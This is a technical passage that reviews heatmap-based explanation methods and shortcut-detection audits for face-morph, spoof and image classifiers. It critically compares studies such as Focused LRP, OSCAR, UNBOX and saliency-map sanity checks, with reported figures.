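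The researchers suspected that a detector trained on complete morphs might learn to use the eyes and ignore the rest, since the eyes alone could be enough to get the training examples right. They therefore also made partial morphs, in which only some of four regions (left eye, right eye, nose and mouth) came from the blended image. They trained four networks:

- The ordinary network learned from genuine photographs and complete morphs.
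- The one-region network also learned from partial morphs with a single forged region.
- The mixed network learned from partial morphs with one to four forged regions.
- The region-label network began with the task of naming the forged regions, and then learned to separate genuine photographs from morphs.

The EERs on the standard test were 3.1%, 7.2%, 6.1% and 2.8%, so the ordinary network was nearly as good as the best. However, it missed most of the partial morphs with one forged region. The table compares its detection rates on these morphs with those of the one-region and region-label networks. The "share" columns give the part of the LRP relevance that fell on the forged region.

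| Forged region | Ordinary: detected | Ordinary: share | One-region: detected | One-region: share | Region-label: detected | Region-label: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 25% | 84% | 81% | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Right eye | 21% | 91% | 89% | 92% | 93% | 0% |
| Nose | 14% | 47% | 79% | 97% | 90% | 19% |
| Mouth | 13% | 35% | 71% | 68% | 79% | 13% |

The ordinary network's results for the nose and mouth support the suspicion. When only the mouth was forged, 61% of the relevance was on the two eyes, which were genuine. Seibold and colleagues conclude that this network represents the nose and mouth only weakly. Training on partial morphs moved the relevance to the forged region in most cases and made the detector far more sensitive to that region, but it also raised the one-region and mixed networks' error rates on the standard test.

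The region-label network does not fit this interpretation. It detected 93% of the morphs with a forged right eye, yet 98% of the relevance was on the genuine left eye and none was on the forged one. This network was the best of the four detectors, but it would have failed a test that required the relevance to fall on the forged region.

Seibold and colleagues suggest that this network compares parts of the face with each other. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 when the left eye looks genuine and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for the right eye. A third unit subtracts the right activation from the left and outputs the result if it is positive, which indicates a morph. When only the right eye is forged, the activations are 1 and 0, so the third unit outputs 1. The left eye contributed 1 · 1 = 1 to this output and the right eye 0 · (−1) = 0, so LRP assigns all the relevance to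 the genuine left eye and none to the right, even though the output is positive because the right eye is forged. If the examiner replaced the forged eye with a genuine one, both activations would be 1 and the output would fall to 0, revealing the forged eye's influence.

The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation, but their other heatmaps fit it. When they forged every region except one, the relevance was mostly on the genuine region. In their white paper, Berghoff and colleagues list the underlying limitation as an open issue: these attribution methods weren't designed to uncover how several areas of an image work together.

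The shares depend on how the heatmaps were processed. Some units are active for every image, so Seibold and colleagues subtracted the average relevance at each pixel, then dropped all negative values. They included only images for which the network gave "morph" a probability of at least 0.1. The four regions' shares add up to about 100%, so they seem to be fractions of the relevance in these regions, not in the whole crop. Other choices could have changed the percentages, but would probably not have moved 98% of the relevance from one eye to the other.

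It is also hard to explain a "genuine" decision with a heatmap. When a detector finds a trace of editing, the heatmap can highlight it. When the detector finds none, it labels the picture genuine because every region lacks such traces, so there is no single place to highlight.

### Focused LRP and the replacement test

In *Focused LRP*, Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert (2021) tried to make heatmaps mark the traces themselves, mainly to help human inspectors. Ordinary LRP starts from the network's final output, after the last layers have combined and compared the earlier layers' outputs. Focused LRP starts just before those last layers, where the network they used has a 7 by 7 grid of positions with 512 units at each.

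At each position, the researchers chose the unit whose higher activation for morphs best separated them from genuine photographs in the training data. This gave 49 units. For a new image, each unit starts with relevance based on its activation and on how well it separated the training images, and the usual LRP rules carry this relevance down to the pixels. The method leaves out the final comparison, so it is less likely to mark a genuine eye because the other one is forged. For the same reason, it doesn't fully explain the network's decision. It shows where the network detected something typical of morphs, but the last layers may not have used it.

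To compare heatmaps, Seibold and colleagues replaced the most relevant pixels of each morph with the corresponding pixels from one of the two original photographs, which they had aligned with the morph. They widened and blurred the edges of the replaced areas to avoid visible cuts. They preferred this to filling the pixels with grey or random noise, which would produce an image unlike any aligned face. If a heatmap marks the evidence for a morph, replacing only a few pixels should lower the network's confidence or change its classification.

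The data consisted of about 2,000 genuine photographs and as many morphs, with 20% set aside for testing. The detector's equal error rate was 3.3%. The researchers compared Focused LRP with ordinary LRP and with sensitivity maps, which score a pixel by how much a tiny change to it would change the output. Replacing the pixels marked by sensitivity maps increased the network's error rate the most, followed by those marked by Focused LRP and then ordinary LRP.

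By the test's main measure, the new method did worse than an older, simpler one. Seibold and colleagues argue that sensitivity maps find the pixels that most easily change the decision, which are not always the pixels with traces of morphing. In support, they report that replacing the pixels marked by Focused LRP reduced the activity of the 49 morph-sensitive units the most. The method's design partly guarantees this result, because Focused LRP starts from those units.

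Focused LRP may be more useful when the detector is unsure. The detector gave 6.1% of the test morphs a probability below 0.9 of being morphs, and the two LRP methods marked very different pixels on these images. In three examples of missed morphs, ordinary LRP assigned most of the relevance to an eye, while Focused LRP marked visible flaws elsewhere in the face. These examples were selected, and the researchers note that nobody can know which pixels a perfect heatmap would mark.

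The replacement test also requires the original photographs. A laboratory has them for morphs it made itself, but not for a suspicious passport photo or a face produced entirely by an image generator.

### Judging attack detectors by their explanations

Researchers studying presentation attack detection raised the question of whether heatmaps should count in the evaluation. In *Interpretable Biometrics* (2020), Sequeira, Silva and colleagues criticised the habit of evaluating detectors only by the labels they predict. A journal version, *An exploratory study of interpretability for face presentation attack detection*, followed in 2021. João Ribeiro Pinto, one of the researchers, describes the experiments in his thesis, *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023).

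The thesis lists four properties that a good detector's explanations should have. The detector should use the same information in a sample whether or not the sample was in the training data, and should process an attack similarly whether or not it was trained on that kind of attack. Its explanations should be similar for different samples with the same predicted label. It should use regions that a person would look at to reach the same decision. The first three properties concern consistency, which a program can measure, and the fourth is a plausibility test.

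The researchers used ROSE-Youtu, a dataset of 3,497 videos of twenty people with seven kinds of attack, including printed photos, laptop screens and paper masks. They trained small networks on face crops, some with one kind of attack and others with six, keeping the seventh for testing. Equal error rates ranged from 0.7% to 12.7% for networks tested on the attack they were trained on, and from 4.8% to 25.3% for networks tested on the attack left out of training.

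The researchers made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, the most common method in this field. It takes the grids of activations in a late layer, weights each grid by its average effect on the chosen class, and adds them up. Like LRP, it needs access to the network's interior. Its heatmaps are coarse. To compare two heatmaps, the researchers multiplied each by the photograph, passed the results through a face recognition network, and measured the distance between the two sets of features.

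The heatmaps varied less between networks trained on six attacks than between networks trained on one. According to the thesis, this suggests that varied training data lead to more robust detectors. But part of the difference may come from overlap in the training data, since any two six-attack networks were trained on five of the same kinds of attack, while two one-attack networks had none in common. Similar heatmaps also don't establish that the networks use the right evidence, because all of them could learn the same irrelevant cue if it appeared in every training set.

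In the thesis, Pinto calls for performance metrics based on explanations, but admits that there is no agreed definition of a good explanation and suggests combining the opinions of several experts. Until there is one, these metrics can be used to compare detectors but not to establish that any of them is sound.

### Evidence beside the face

In *Myope Models*, Neto, Sequeira and Cardoso (2021) give reasons against applying a target such as "at least 90% of the relevance on the face" to attack detectors. They trained the same networks on tight face crops and on complete images. One network, which also learned to name the kind of attack, had an equal error rate of 1.26% on ROSE-Youtu with crops and 0.24% with the background included. When they tested it on two other datasets, including the background lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 3.9% on one and from 26.1% to 13.9% on the other.

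The gains on other datasets suggest that the background contained evidence that was not specific to one recording room. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, indicate what some of this evidence might be. They highlighted reflections for an attack with a screen, the pin holding up the photo for a printed photo, and the mask itself for a paper mask. *Self-Supervised Face Presentation Attack Detection with Dynamic Grayscale Snippets* (2022) reports similar heatmaps, highlighting paper artefacts and the edges of tablets.

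Reflections on a screen are good evidence of an attack wherever they appear in the picture. The pin is a less reliable cue. It shows that the face is a photograph, but an attacker can hold the photograph by hand, and a detector that depends on pins would miss that attack. Both cues lie outside the face and would lower the relevance share equally, so someone has to look at what the detector found there. Neto and colleagues show only one heatmap per category of attack, all from the same person, so readers cannot tell how often their network relied on pins.

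### What later papers have done with heatmaps

*Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM* (Shadman, Murshed and Hussain, 2025) builds on the work of Sequeira and colleagues. Its detector, trained on part of the CelebA-Spoof dataset, missed 12.4% of the dataset's attacks and rejected 0.95% of its live faces. Ensemble-CAM averages the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM, and keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the picture.

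The three heatmaps were much alike on two photographs of attacks but completely different on two photographs of live faces. Averaging them produces a single heatmap but doesn't show which of the three, if any, was right. For one of the live faces, two of the three most important regions in the averaged heatmap were outside the face. Shadman and colleagues report this as part of the explanation but don't ask whether it points to a fault in the detector. A feature check would have started with those regions, for instance by changing them and running the detector again.

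Ensemble-CAM was tested by covering everything in each picture except the tenth it marked. The detector changed its answer for 15.9% of the test images, compared with 26.9% when random regions of the same size were left visible instead. The marked regions therefore preserved the answer more often than random ones did, but a random tenth still preserved it in 73% of cases, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the detector had originally relied on the visible region.

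*Generalized Disguise Makeup Presentation Attack Detection Using an Attention-Guided Patch-Based Framework* (2026) makes the heatmap part of the detector, using Grad-CAM to decide how much weight each patch of the face gets in a later stage. The heatmaps were strongest on the altered parts of disguised faces, and around the eyes, cheeks and mouth of live ones. The paper says that they confirm that the network has learned meaningful patterns. The locations look plausible, but they can't confirm what the network has extracted from them. Because the heatmap sets the patch weights, an error in it could also affect the decision.

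Researchers still compare detectors by their error rates. *MADPromptS* (2025), a morph detector that matches images with text descriptions, and *FD-MAD* (2026), another morph detector, both use the error measures of the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. *MADPromptS* also includes heatmaps as supporting illustrations. Researchers have taken up the 2020 proposal mostly by showing more heatmaps, which do not yet serve as a pass-or-fail test for detectors.

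### Camera noise and compression on the face

Even a perfectly reliable heatmap would show only which regions a detector relies on, not what it responds to there. Two morph detectors could both have 95% of their relevance on the face but respond to different features. One might react to the doubled edge that blending leaves around the iris, and the other to JPEG compression, because the genuine photographs in its training data were compressed and the morphs were not. Compression affects the whole picture, but the second detector may measure it best around the eyes, where there is most fine detail, so its heatmap could look just like the first one's.

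Cropping the picture makes the problem easier to overlook. The morph detectors in both papers by Seibold and colleagues received only the inner face, so 100% of the relevance would fall on the face whatever the detectors had learned. The crop prevents them from using the background, but every pixel of the face still carries camera noise and traces of how the file was processed.

In 2018, Seibold and colleagues tried to keep their networks from relying on general traces of image processing by adding four altered versions of every genuine photograph and every morph to the training data, two with blur and two with noise. This made the low-level differences a less reliable cue, but the relevance shares they reported can't show whether the networks had stopped using them.

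Location is even less informative for detectors designed to use fine noise, such as Ramachandra's detector and *FD-MAD*, which analyses residuals in the frequency domain. An examiner needs to know which component of the signal matters, and a pixel heatmap doesn't separate the components. Voice detectors have the same problem. An examiner could mark the spoken parts of a recording and calculate their relevance share, but the microphone's hum continues underneath the speech.

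To tell the two imaginary detectors apart, the examiner needs an intervention, such as the JPEG test that Grommelt and colleagues used on detectors of generated images. Light compression would hardly affect the detector that looks for doubled edges, but would push the other's score towards "genuine". The heatmap can show where such a change is most likely to matter, but the examiner still has to think of testing for compression.

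## Searching a dataset for cues nobody has named

An examiner who has no particular cue in mind can't start with an intervention. Heatmaps can reveal an unexpected cue, but only if somebody looks at enough of them. If an irrelevant cue affects 2% of the images in a class, an examiner who looks at 50 randomly chosen heatmaps from that class has a 64% chance of seeing the cue at least once. The chance of seeing it more than once is only 26%, and a single odd heatmap is easy to dismiss as an accident.

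### Grouping heatmaps by similarity

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue padding around the aeroplanes with a program they called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. It works on one class at a time:

1. It computes a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. It shrinks all the heatmaps to the same small size, so that they can be compared cell by cell.
3. It measures how similar the heatmaps are and divides them into clusters.
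4. A person looks at images from each cluster, starting with the unusual ones, and decides what the model seems to be using there.

The third step gives the method its name. The program puts the similarities into a table S and subtracts it from a table D, which has each heatmap's total similarity to the others on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

L = D − S

The eigenvalues of L (its "spectrum") indicate how many clusters there are. For example, if four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros is the number of separate clusters. If the similarity between the pairs is 0.1 instead, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. Only one eigenvalue is now zero, but the jump from 0.4 to 2.2 still indicates two clusters.

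For the horse photographs, the clusters separated the images in which the classifier used the copyright tag from those in which it used the horse and rider or the hurdles. Nobody had to suspect the tag beforehand, but a person still had to do the plausibility test by looking at the clusters and recognising that a tag is not evidence of a horse.

The method can miss two kinds of cue. Because it compares heatmaps by position, it groups images with a tag that is always in the same corner, but may not group images with a cue that moves around the picture. It also produces no unusual cluster when a model uses the same irrelevant cue in every image of a class. In the earlier example of the two live-face detectors, nearly all the wall model's heatmaps would look alike, and the examiner would have to recognize that the one large cluster reflects the fault.

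### Comparing the model with one trained on the suspected cue

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces inspecting clusters with a statistical test called OSCAR. The auditor has to name an attribute that might be behind the shortcut, such as the patient's sex, and have a label for it on every image, but nobody has to mark the suspicious region or even be able to see it.

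One experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The researchers trained the audited model to recognise blond hair using images of 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men and only 25 of each of the other two combinations. Gender therefore predicted hair colour in the training data, although it was irrelevant to the task. OSCAR compares this model with a reference model, trained on the same task with data in which gender and hair colour are roughly unrelated, and a gender model, trained to distinguish men from women using the same data as the reference model.

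For each image and each model, OSCAR divides the heatmap into regions and ranks them by importance. It then takes the median rank of each region over the whole test set, which leaves one list of ranks per model. If the audited model uses gender, its list should resemble the gender model's list. The two might also be similar for an innocent reason, for instance because every model gives little weight to the corners. OSCAR therefore calculates a partial correlation, which removes whatever resemblance the reference model can account for. With A for the audited model, G for the gender model, R for the reference model and r for the ordinary correlation between two lists, the partial correlation is

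(r_AG − r_AR·r_GR) / √((1 − r_AR²)·(1 − r_GR²))

Suppose the audited and gender models correlate at 0.8, and each correlates with the reference model at 0.6. The partial correlation between the audited and gender models, controlling for the reference model, is 0.44/0.64, or about 0.69, so much of the resemblance remains. If the two had correlated at only 0.36, the partial correlation would be zero.

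The researchers ran the same test on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and recognising Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The attribute in both cases was the patient's sex. For models trained on strongly skewed data, the partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. As the researchers added more images that broke the pattern, the correlations fell to about zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

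Finding a cue inside a network is not enough to show that the network's answers depend on it. Achara and colleagues also checked whether a simple classifier could read gender from the internal numbers of their models. It scored 0.982 on the skewed CelebA model and 0.972 on the balanced one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Both models represented gender almost equally well, although the skewed one did far worse on its worst group.

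OSCAR also computes p-values by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled lists correlate as strongly as the real ones. This treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring regions share much of the same information. The main experiments used Grad-CAM, whose heatmap for ResNet-50 has only 49 values before the program enlarges it to the size of the photograph, and all the grids in the study have more regions than that. The p-values are therefore probably too small. The partial correlation itself, and its fall when the training data became more balanced, are better evidence.

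A certifier would also need balanced training data from the manufacturer to build the reference model and, usually, access to the network's internals to produce the heatmaps. The images must be roughly aligned, as passport photos are, so that a given region shows the same part of the subject in every image.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR produces a single map for the whole dataset. If a model uses the chin in some photographs and the collar in others, the median can blur the two together. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the partial correlation separately for each image. It records how much each region adds to the resemblance with the attribute model (the shortcut map) and with the reference model (the task map).

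A program then looks for patterns that recur across these maps. The preferred version uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image as a mixture of a few basic patterns (eight in the main experiments). An image can therefore belong partly to several groups, which suits a model that combines several cues. For each group, the auditor sees a pair of average maps, the images that fit the group best, and the error rate on those images.

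The researchers tested this on faces, chest X-rays, birds, tissue samples and skin lesions. In one group of face photographs, the hair-colour model was wrong on nine of the ten most typical images, compared with about 13% of the whole test set. Nine of the ten images showed men, and eight showed people with blond hair. But the auditor needs labels for gender and hair colour to use the method, and a plain table of error rates for the four combinations would also have pointed to blond men, although it would not have located the cue as the groups do.

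The evidence for those locations is mixed. Achara and colleagues masked an eighth of each image and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst of the four combinations of label and attribute. For the ResNet-50 face model, masking the regions with the highest task scores widened the gap by 42 points, while masking random regions widened it by 11, so the task maps do mark something the model relies on. If the shortcut maps mark what misleads the model, masking those regions should narrow the gap. It did so in only 5 of 20 comparisons, and in four of those five, masking random regions also narrowed the gap, though by less. The researchers note that masking can itself disturb a model and that a cue may be spread over the whole image, as differences in tissue staining are.

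### Searching with only the output probabilities

Both methods by Achara and colleagues still require a named attribute. SpRAy does not, but its usual heatmaps require access to the network's internals. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the auditor can send images to a classifier and receive probabilities.

The search is a loop that starts with a short description such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator turns the description into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability of the class under study. One language model receives a summary of whether the probability is rising and how much further it must rise, and suggests changes. A second language model then rewrites the description. The program also keeps a list of the most successful words, testing each one by generating a picture from that word alone. The loop ends when the classifier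 has assigned ten pictures in a row to the class, or after 1,000 rounds. A round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so searching one class can take more than four hours.

The program outputs the words that remain. For a network trained on ImageNet, the "snorkel" class often responded to pictures of waves and sea animals with no snorkel, and "space bar" responded to scenes of people typing. To look for shortcuts on Waterbirds, Carnemolla and colleagues gave the program only the subject area, with the starting description "a picture of a bird". Another model listed the contents of each generated picture that got a high probability. "Branch" was a typical word for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds, which matches the dataset's known shortcut.

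However, these words may come from the image generator rather than the classifier. A generator prompted for a duck will often add a pond, because most photographs of ducks include one. "Water" would therefore appear in a list of what successful pictures contain, even if the classifier uses only the bird. To test for this, an examiner could generate the same ducks in a forest and see whether the classifier's probability falls.

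Carnemolla and colleagues also tested the words by using them to sort the training images into typical and untypical backgrounds, then retraining a classifier to do well on both. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the retraining used the true group labels. On CelebA, the corresponding figures were 90.0%, 47.7% and 90.0%. The words therefore describe the division in the data very well. However, the test doesn't show what the original classifier used, and it needs the training images, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

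The larger obstacle for biometric products is that the method can find only cues that can be described in words. Carnemolla and colleagues report that it failed on the howler monkey class, where many photographs have dense foliage with subtle textures. Camera noise and compression traces are even harder to describe, and a generator can't be relied on to reproduce them. A morph detector would pose a further problem because every picture it received would be artificial.

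### Language models as judges of plausibility

After a search finds a possible cue, a person still has to identify it and judge whether the task justifies using it. Two studies from 2026 use language models for part of this work.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, to name the cues. A program first silences short segments of a recording, or replaces them with noise, to find which ones the classifier depends on. It keeps the most important tenth and sets the rest to zero. Six audio-language models then each describe what remains. Another language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and picks out up to five recurring sounds typical of that class. A sound stays on the list if the descriptions from at least three of the six models independently led to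 it.

To check the list against known answers, the researchers trained ten classifiers for everyday sounds. In the training data for five of them, the target sound always came with a second one, such as applause with laughter. Testing without the second sound showed that four of the five had learned to rely on it. The fifth, a classifier for dogs, had not learned to use the ticking of clocks.

| Target and added sound | Recall with the added sound | Recall without it | What the program named |
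|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | Barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Recall here is the average of the rate at which the classifier recognised the target sound and the rate at which it correctly rejected the others. The program clearly identified three of the four shortcuts but described the fourth, the wind, only as a "continuous sound".

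Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their scoring is lenient. A classifier trained without an added sound counted as a success if its list included the target sound, even if other sounds were listed too. The applause classifier's list also included "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion". The researchers attribute "beep" to music and "crowd noise" to crowds in the recordings, both of which could be real shortcuts, and "explosion" to a burst of clapping mistaken for one. An auditor without the answers would have had to investigate all three. The check covers ten classifiers and no human listeners, so it can't show how often a person would reach the right conclusion from the same list.

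The method would probably also miss the best-known shortcut in spoof detection, the length of the silence before the first word. It sets everything outside the important segments to zero, so if the important segment is silent, the language models receive a recording with almost nothing to describe.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a feature is justified. Its example is a classifier that detects a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is plainly visible on the image, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. In the training set of 1,152 X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did.

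The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the internal numbers of an image model as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, then labelled what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 for real evidence of a collapsed lung to 10 for a clearly spurious cue. It gave 38 features a score of at least 8. These features highlighted drains, but also heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and a black strip at its lower edge. In a second version, Claude scored features only on whether they showed a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 scored at least 8.

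The language model did not have the drain labels, so Fel and colleagues could use them to check its choices. They calculated the direction in the image model's internal numbers that separates X-rays with drains from those without. The eight main directions derived from the features the language model chose covered this direction at 0.98, on a scale where 1 is complete. Eight random directions would reach about 0.10. This is good evidence that the selection as a whole captured the drain. It doesn't show whether the individual scores were right or how often a radiologist would agree with them.

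The prompt and the data also made the drain easier for the language model to find. According to its description, the prompt included an instruction to look for medical equipment as well as anything else unrelated to the disease, which narrows the search to a category that contains the drain. The researchers also derived the eight directions from 600 further X-rays that they had balanced by drain status, which an auditor couldn't do without already knowing that drains were the problem.

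### Whether a repair removes the shortcut

Removing a suspected shortcut also helps test whether the classifier relied on it. If it did, removing the cue's influence should improve the classifier's answers on images that break the usual link between the cue and the label.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, added two repairs to SpRAy. Both start with example images that contain the discovered artefact. In the first, the developer adds the artefact to images of other classes and continues training, so that it no longer helps predict the label. Müller and Debus later used a similar approach, putting watermarks on both real and fake speech. In the second, the developer leaves the weights unchanged and removes the direction that represents the artefact from the network's activations whenever the model is used. This takes less computation than the first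 repair, but it can also remove useful information that lies along the same direction.

In both of their studies, Achara and colleagues tried to repair models without retraining them. In the 2025 study, they turned down the regions late in the network that OSCAR had linked to gender and turned up those linked to the task. For the ResNet-50 face model, accuracy on the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. Applying the same adjustments in the wrong places left it at 21%, which suggests that OSCAR had found the right locations. With another network design, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. The repair hardly helped on chest X-rays, where worst-group accuracy went from 26% to 30% for one design and from 35% to 33% for the other. The researchers think this is because fluid around the lungs has no fixed position, so a single map for all images can't separate it from the signs of the patient's sex.

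In the 2026 study, the researchers repeated the repair, and after each round they computed new heatmaps from the altered model and turned down whatever still resembled the attribute model. The table shows the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points, for the vision transformers repaired with the group maps. The last column gives the gap for the reference models, trained on balanced data.

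| Dataset | No repair | After one round | After five rounds | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | 23.7 | 19.7 | 13.9 | 7 |
| Chest X-rays | 36.9 | 24.1 | 16.6 | 10 |
| Waterbirds | 41.6 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 6 |
| Tissue samples | 31.6 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 11 |
| Skin lesions | 38.2 | 30.8 | 31.7 | 14 |

One round did not remove the shortcut. The average partial correlation with the attribute model was still positive on all five datasets, and on four of them further rounds narrowed the gap. Overall accuracy barely fell, and on Waterbirds it rose by 4.5 points. The models apparently used the attribute in more than one region, so suppressing the most obvious one left others in use.

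Even after five rounds, every gap was still well above the gap with balanced training. On Waterbirds, the average partial correlation had fallen slightly below zero, so by OSCAR's own measure the model no longer resembled the background model, but the gap was still 24 points. A developer who relied on that measure alone would have declared the model repaired too early. The measure also covers only cues connected with the named attribute, so it would not have detected a switch to an unrelated cue, such as the size of the bird in the picture.

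In the chest-drain experiment, Fel and colleagues trained a new classifier with a penalty for depending on the directions they had found. Without the penalty, accuracy on the worst group was 33%, and training on balanced data raised it to 56%. Penalising the eight directions from the language model's features worked better than penalising one, and with the best number of directions, several versions matched or exceeded the balanced result. Small differences between the versions mean little, because each test group had only 25 patients and one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The researchers suggest that several directions may have helped because drains vary in position and course, so one direction may not describe them all, or because the classifier may also have been using heart-monitor leads and image borders. Their results don't show which explanation is right. Removing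 the known shortcut did not produce a detector that works for every group, since 56% on a question with two possible answers is only slightly better than guessing.

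## Tests of the checks with planted cues and human reviewers

When a heatmap or a search suggests that a finished model uses a background cue, the examiner usually has no independent way to confirm it. To measure how often a check is right, researchers build models whose faults they know in advance.

### How a planted-cue test works

The researchers add a cue, such as a small tag in the corner, to the training pictures of one class. They train one model on the altered training set and a second model of the same design on the original set, then apply the check to both. It counts as a hit if the check flags the first model and a false alarm if it flags the second.

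They first need to confirm that the first model has learned the cue, because training doesn't guarantee it. When Bolaños and colleagues planted ticking clocks in recordings of dogs, for instance, the classifier ignored the clocks. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a "spurious score" for this purpose. They took pictures without the cue that the model did not assign to the class with the planted cue, added the cue to them, and calculated

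spurious score = pictures that the model now assigns to that class / all pictures tested

If the tag changes the model's answer to that class for 180 of 200 pictures, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every cue in the study. A model with a score of 0.5 would have counted as neither, so the test covers only extreme cases. A real product may combine a cue with good evidence, as the commercial voice detector that Müller and Debus examined seems to do.

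Tests must count both hits and false alarms, because a check that flags every model has a perfect hit rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models rely on a shortcut. A check that flags 90% of the faulty models and 40% of the sound ones raises 450 alarms, of which 90, or one in five, are correct. If it flagged only 5% of the sound models, it would raise 135 alarms, and the same 90 correct ones would make up two-thirds of the total.

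### Heatmaps of scrambled networks

An earlier test needs no planted cue. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a heatmap can't explain what a network has learned if erasing that learning leaves the heatmap unchanged. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They tested Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

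Heatmaps from plain gradients, also called sensitivity maps, and from Grad-CAM changed substantially. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, failed in the same way.

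The heatmaps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any model. A passport photograph has many edges in the face and few in the plain wall behind it, so an edge-like heatmap would give the face a high relevance share even if the classifier used only the wall.

Two other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, and gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel by its gradient. After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, both heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar if the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Taking absolute values avoids some problems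 in a relevance share, but here it would have hidden the only clear evidence that the heatmap had changed.

The warning probably extends to the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. According to research that Adebayo and colleagues cite, this rule gives the same heatmap as gradient-times-input in networks with a common type of unit and no constant terms. The equivalence doesn't cover the other rules commonly used for image networks.

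In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained each network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its accuracy on new pictures was no better than guessing, so it had learned nothing general about the classes. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. Integrated gradients also showed the digit's shape clearly, and an analyst who relied on visual inspection could have mistaken the heatmap for a valid explanation.

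*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the earlier conclusion about guided backpropagation and reported that the result of scrambling the weights depends on the pictures. Its modified test used pictures of two objects, for example a digit and a shape. One model learned to name the digit, another learned to name the shape, and a third had random weights. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the object that determined the label, and their heatmaps differed between the trained models and the random one. A method can therefore fail the 2018 test and still work when the subject and the cue are separate objects.

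Passing either test shows only that the heatmap depends on the model. An examiner also needs to know whether they can use the heatmap to tell a model with a shortcut from one without.

### Cues that nobody has told the examiner about

A 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested the checks with three planted cues: a hospital's letters on a tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. The models were trained to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognise ten breeds of dog. The researchers used a small network and ResNet-50, and trained five copies of each model from different random starting weights.

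The researchers compared four kinds of heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the cue, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and more than 0.75 is high. The table gives results for pictures with the tag. The first figure in each cell is for the model that relied on the tag, and the second is for the sound model.

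| Heatmap method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture. The first figures show that the heatmaps are fairly good at marking a visible tag, but the second show that they also mark it when the model ignores it. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better with the sound model than with the faulty one. On every task, guided backpropagation was the most sensitive method and also came closest to a false alarm. These figures are average similarities, so they don't give a false alarm rate, but an examiner who saw a bright tag in one of these heatmaps would have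 learned little about which model produced it.

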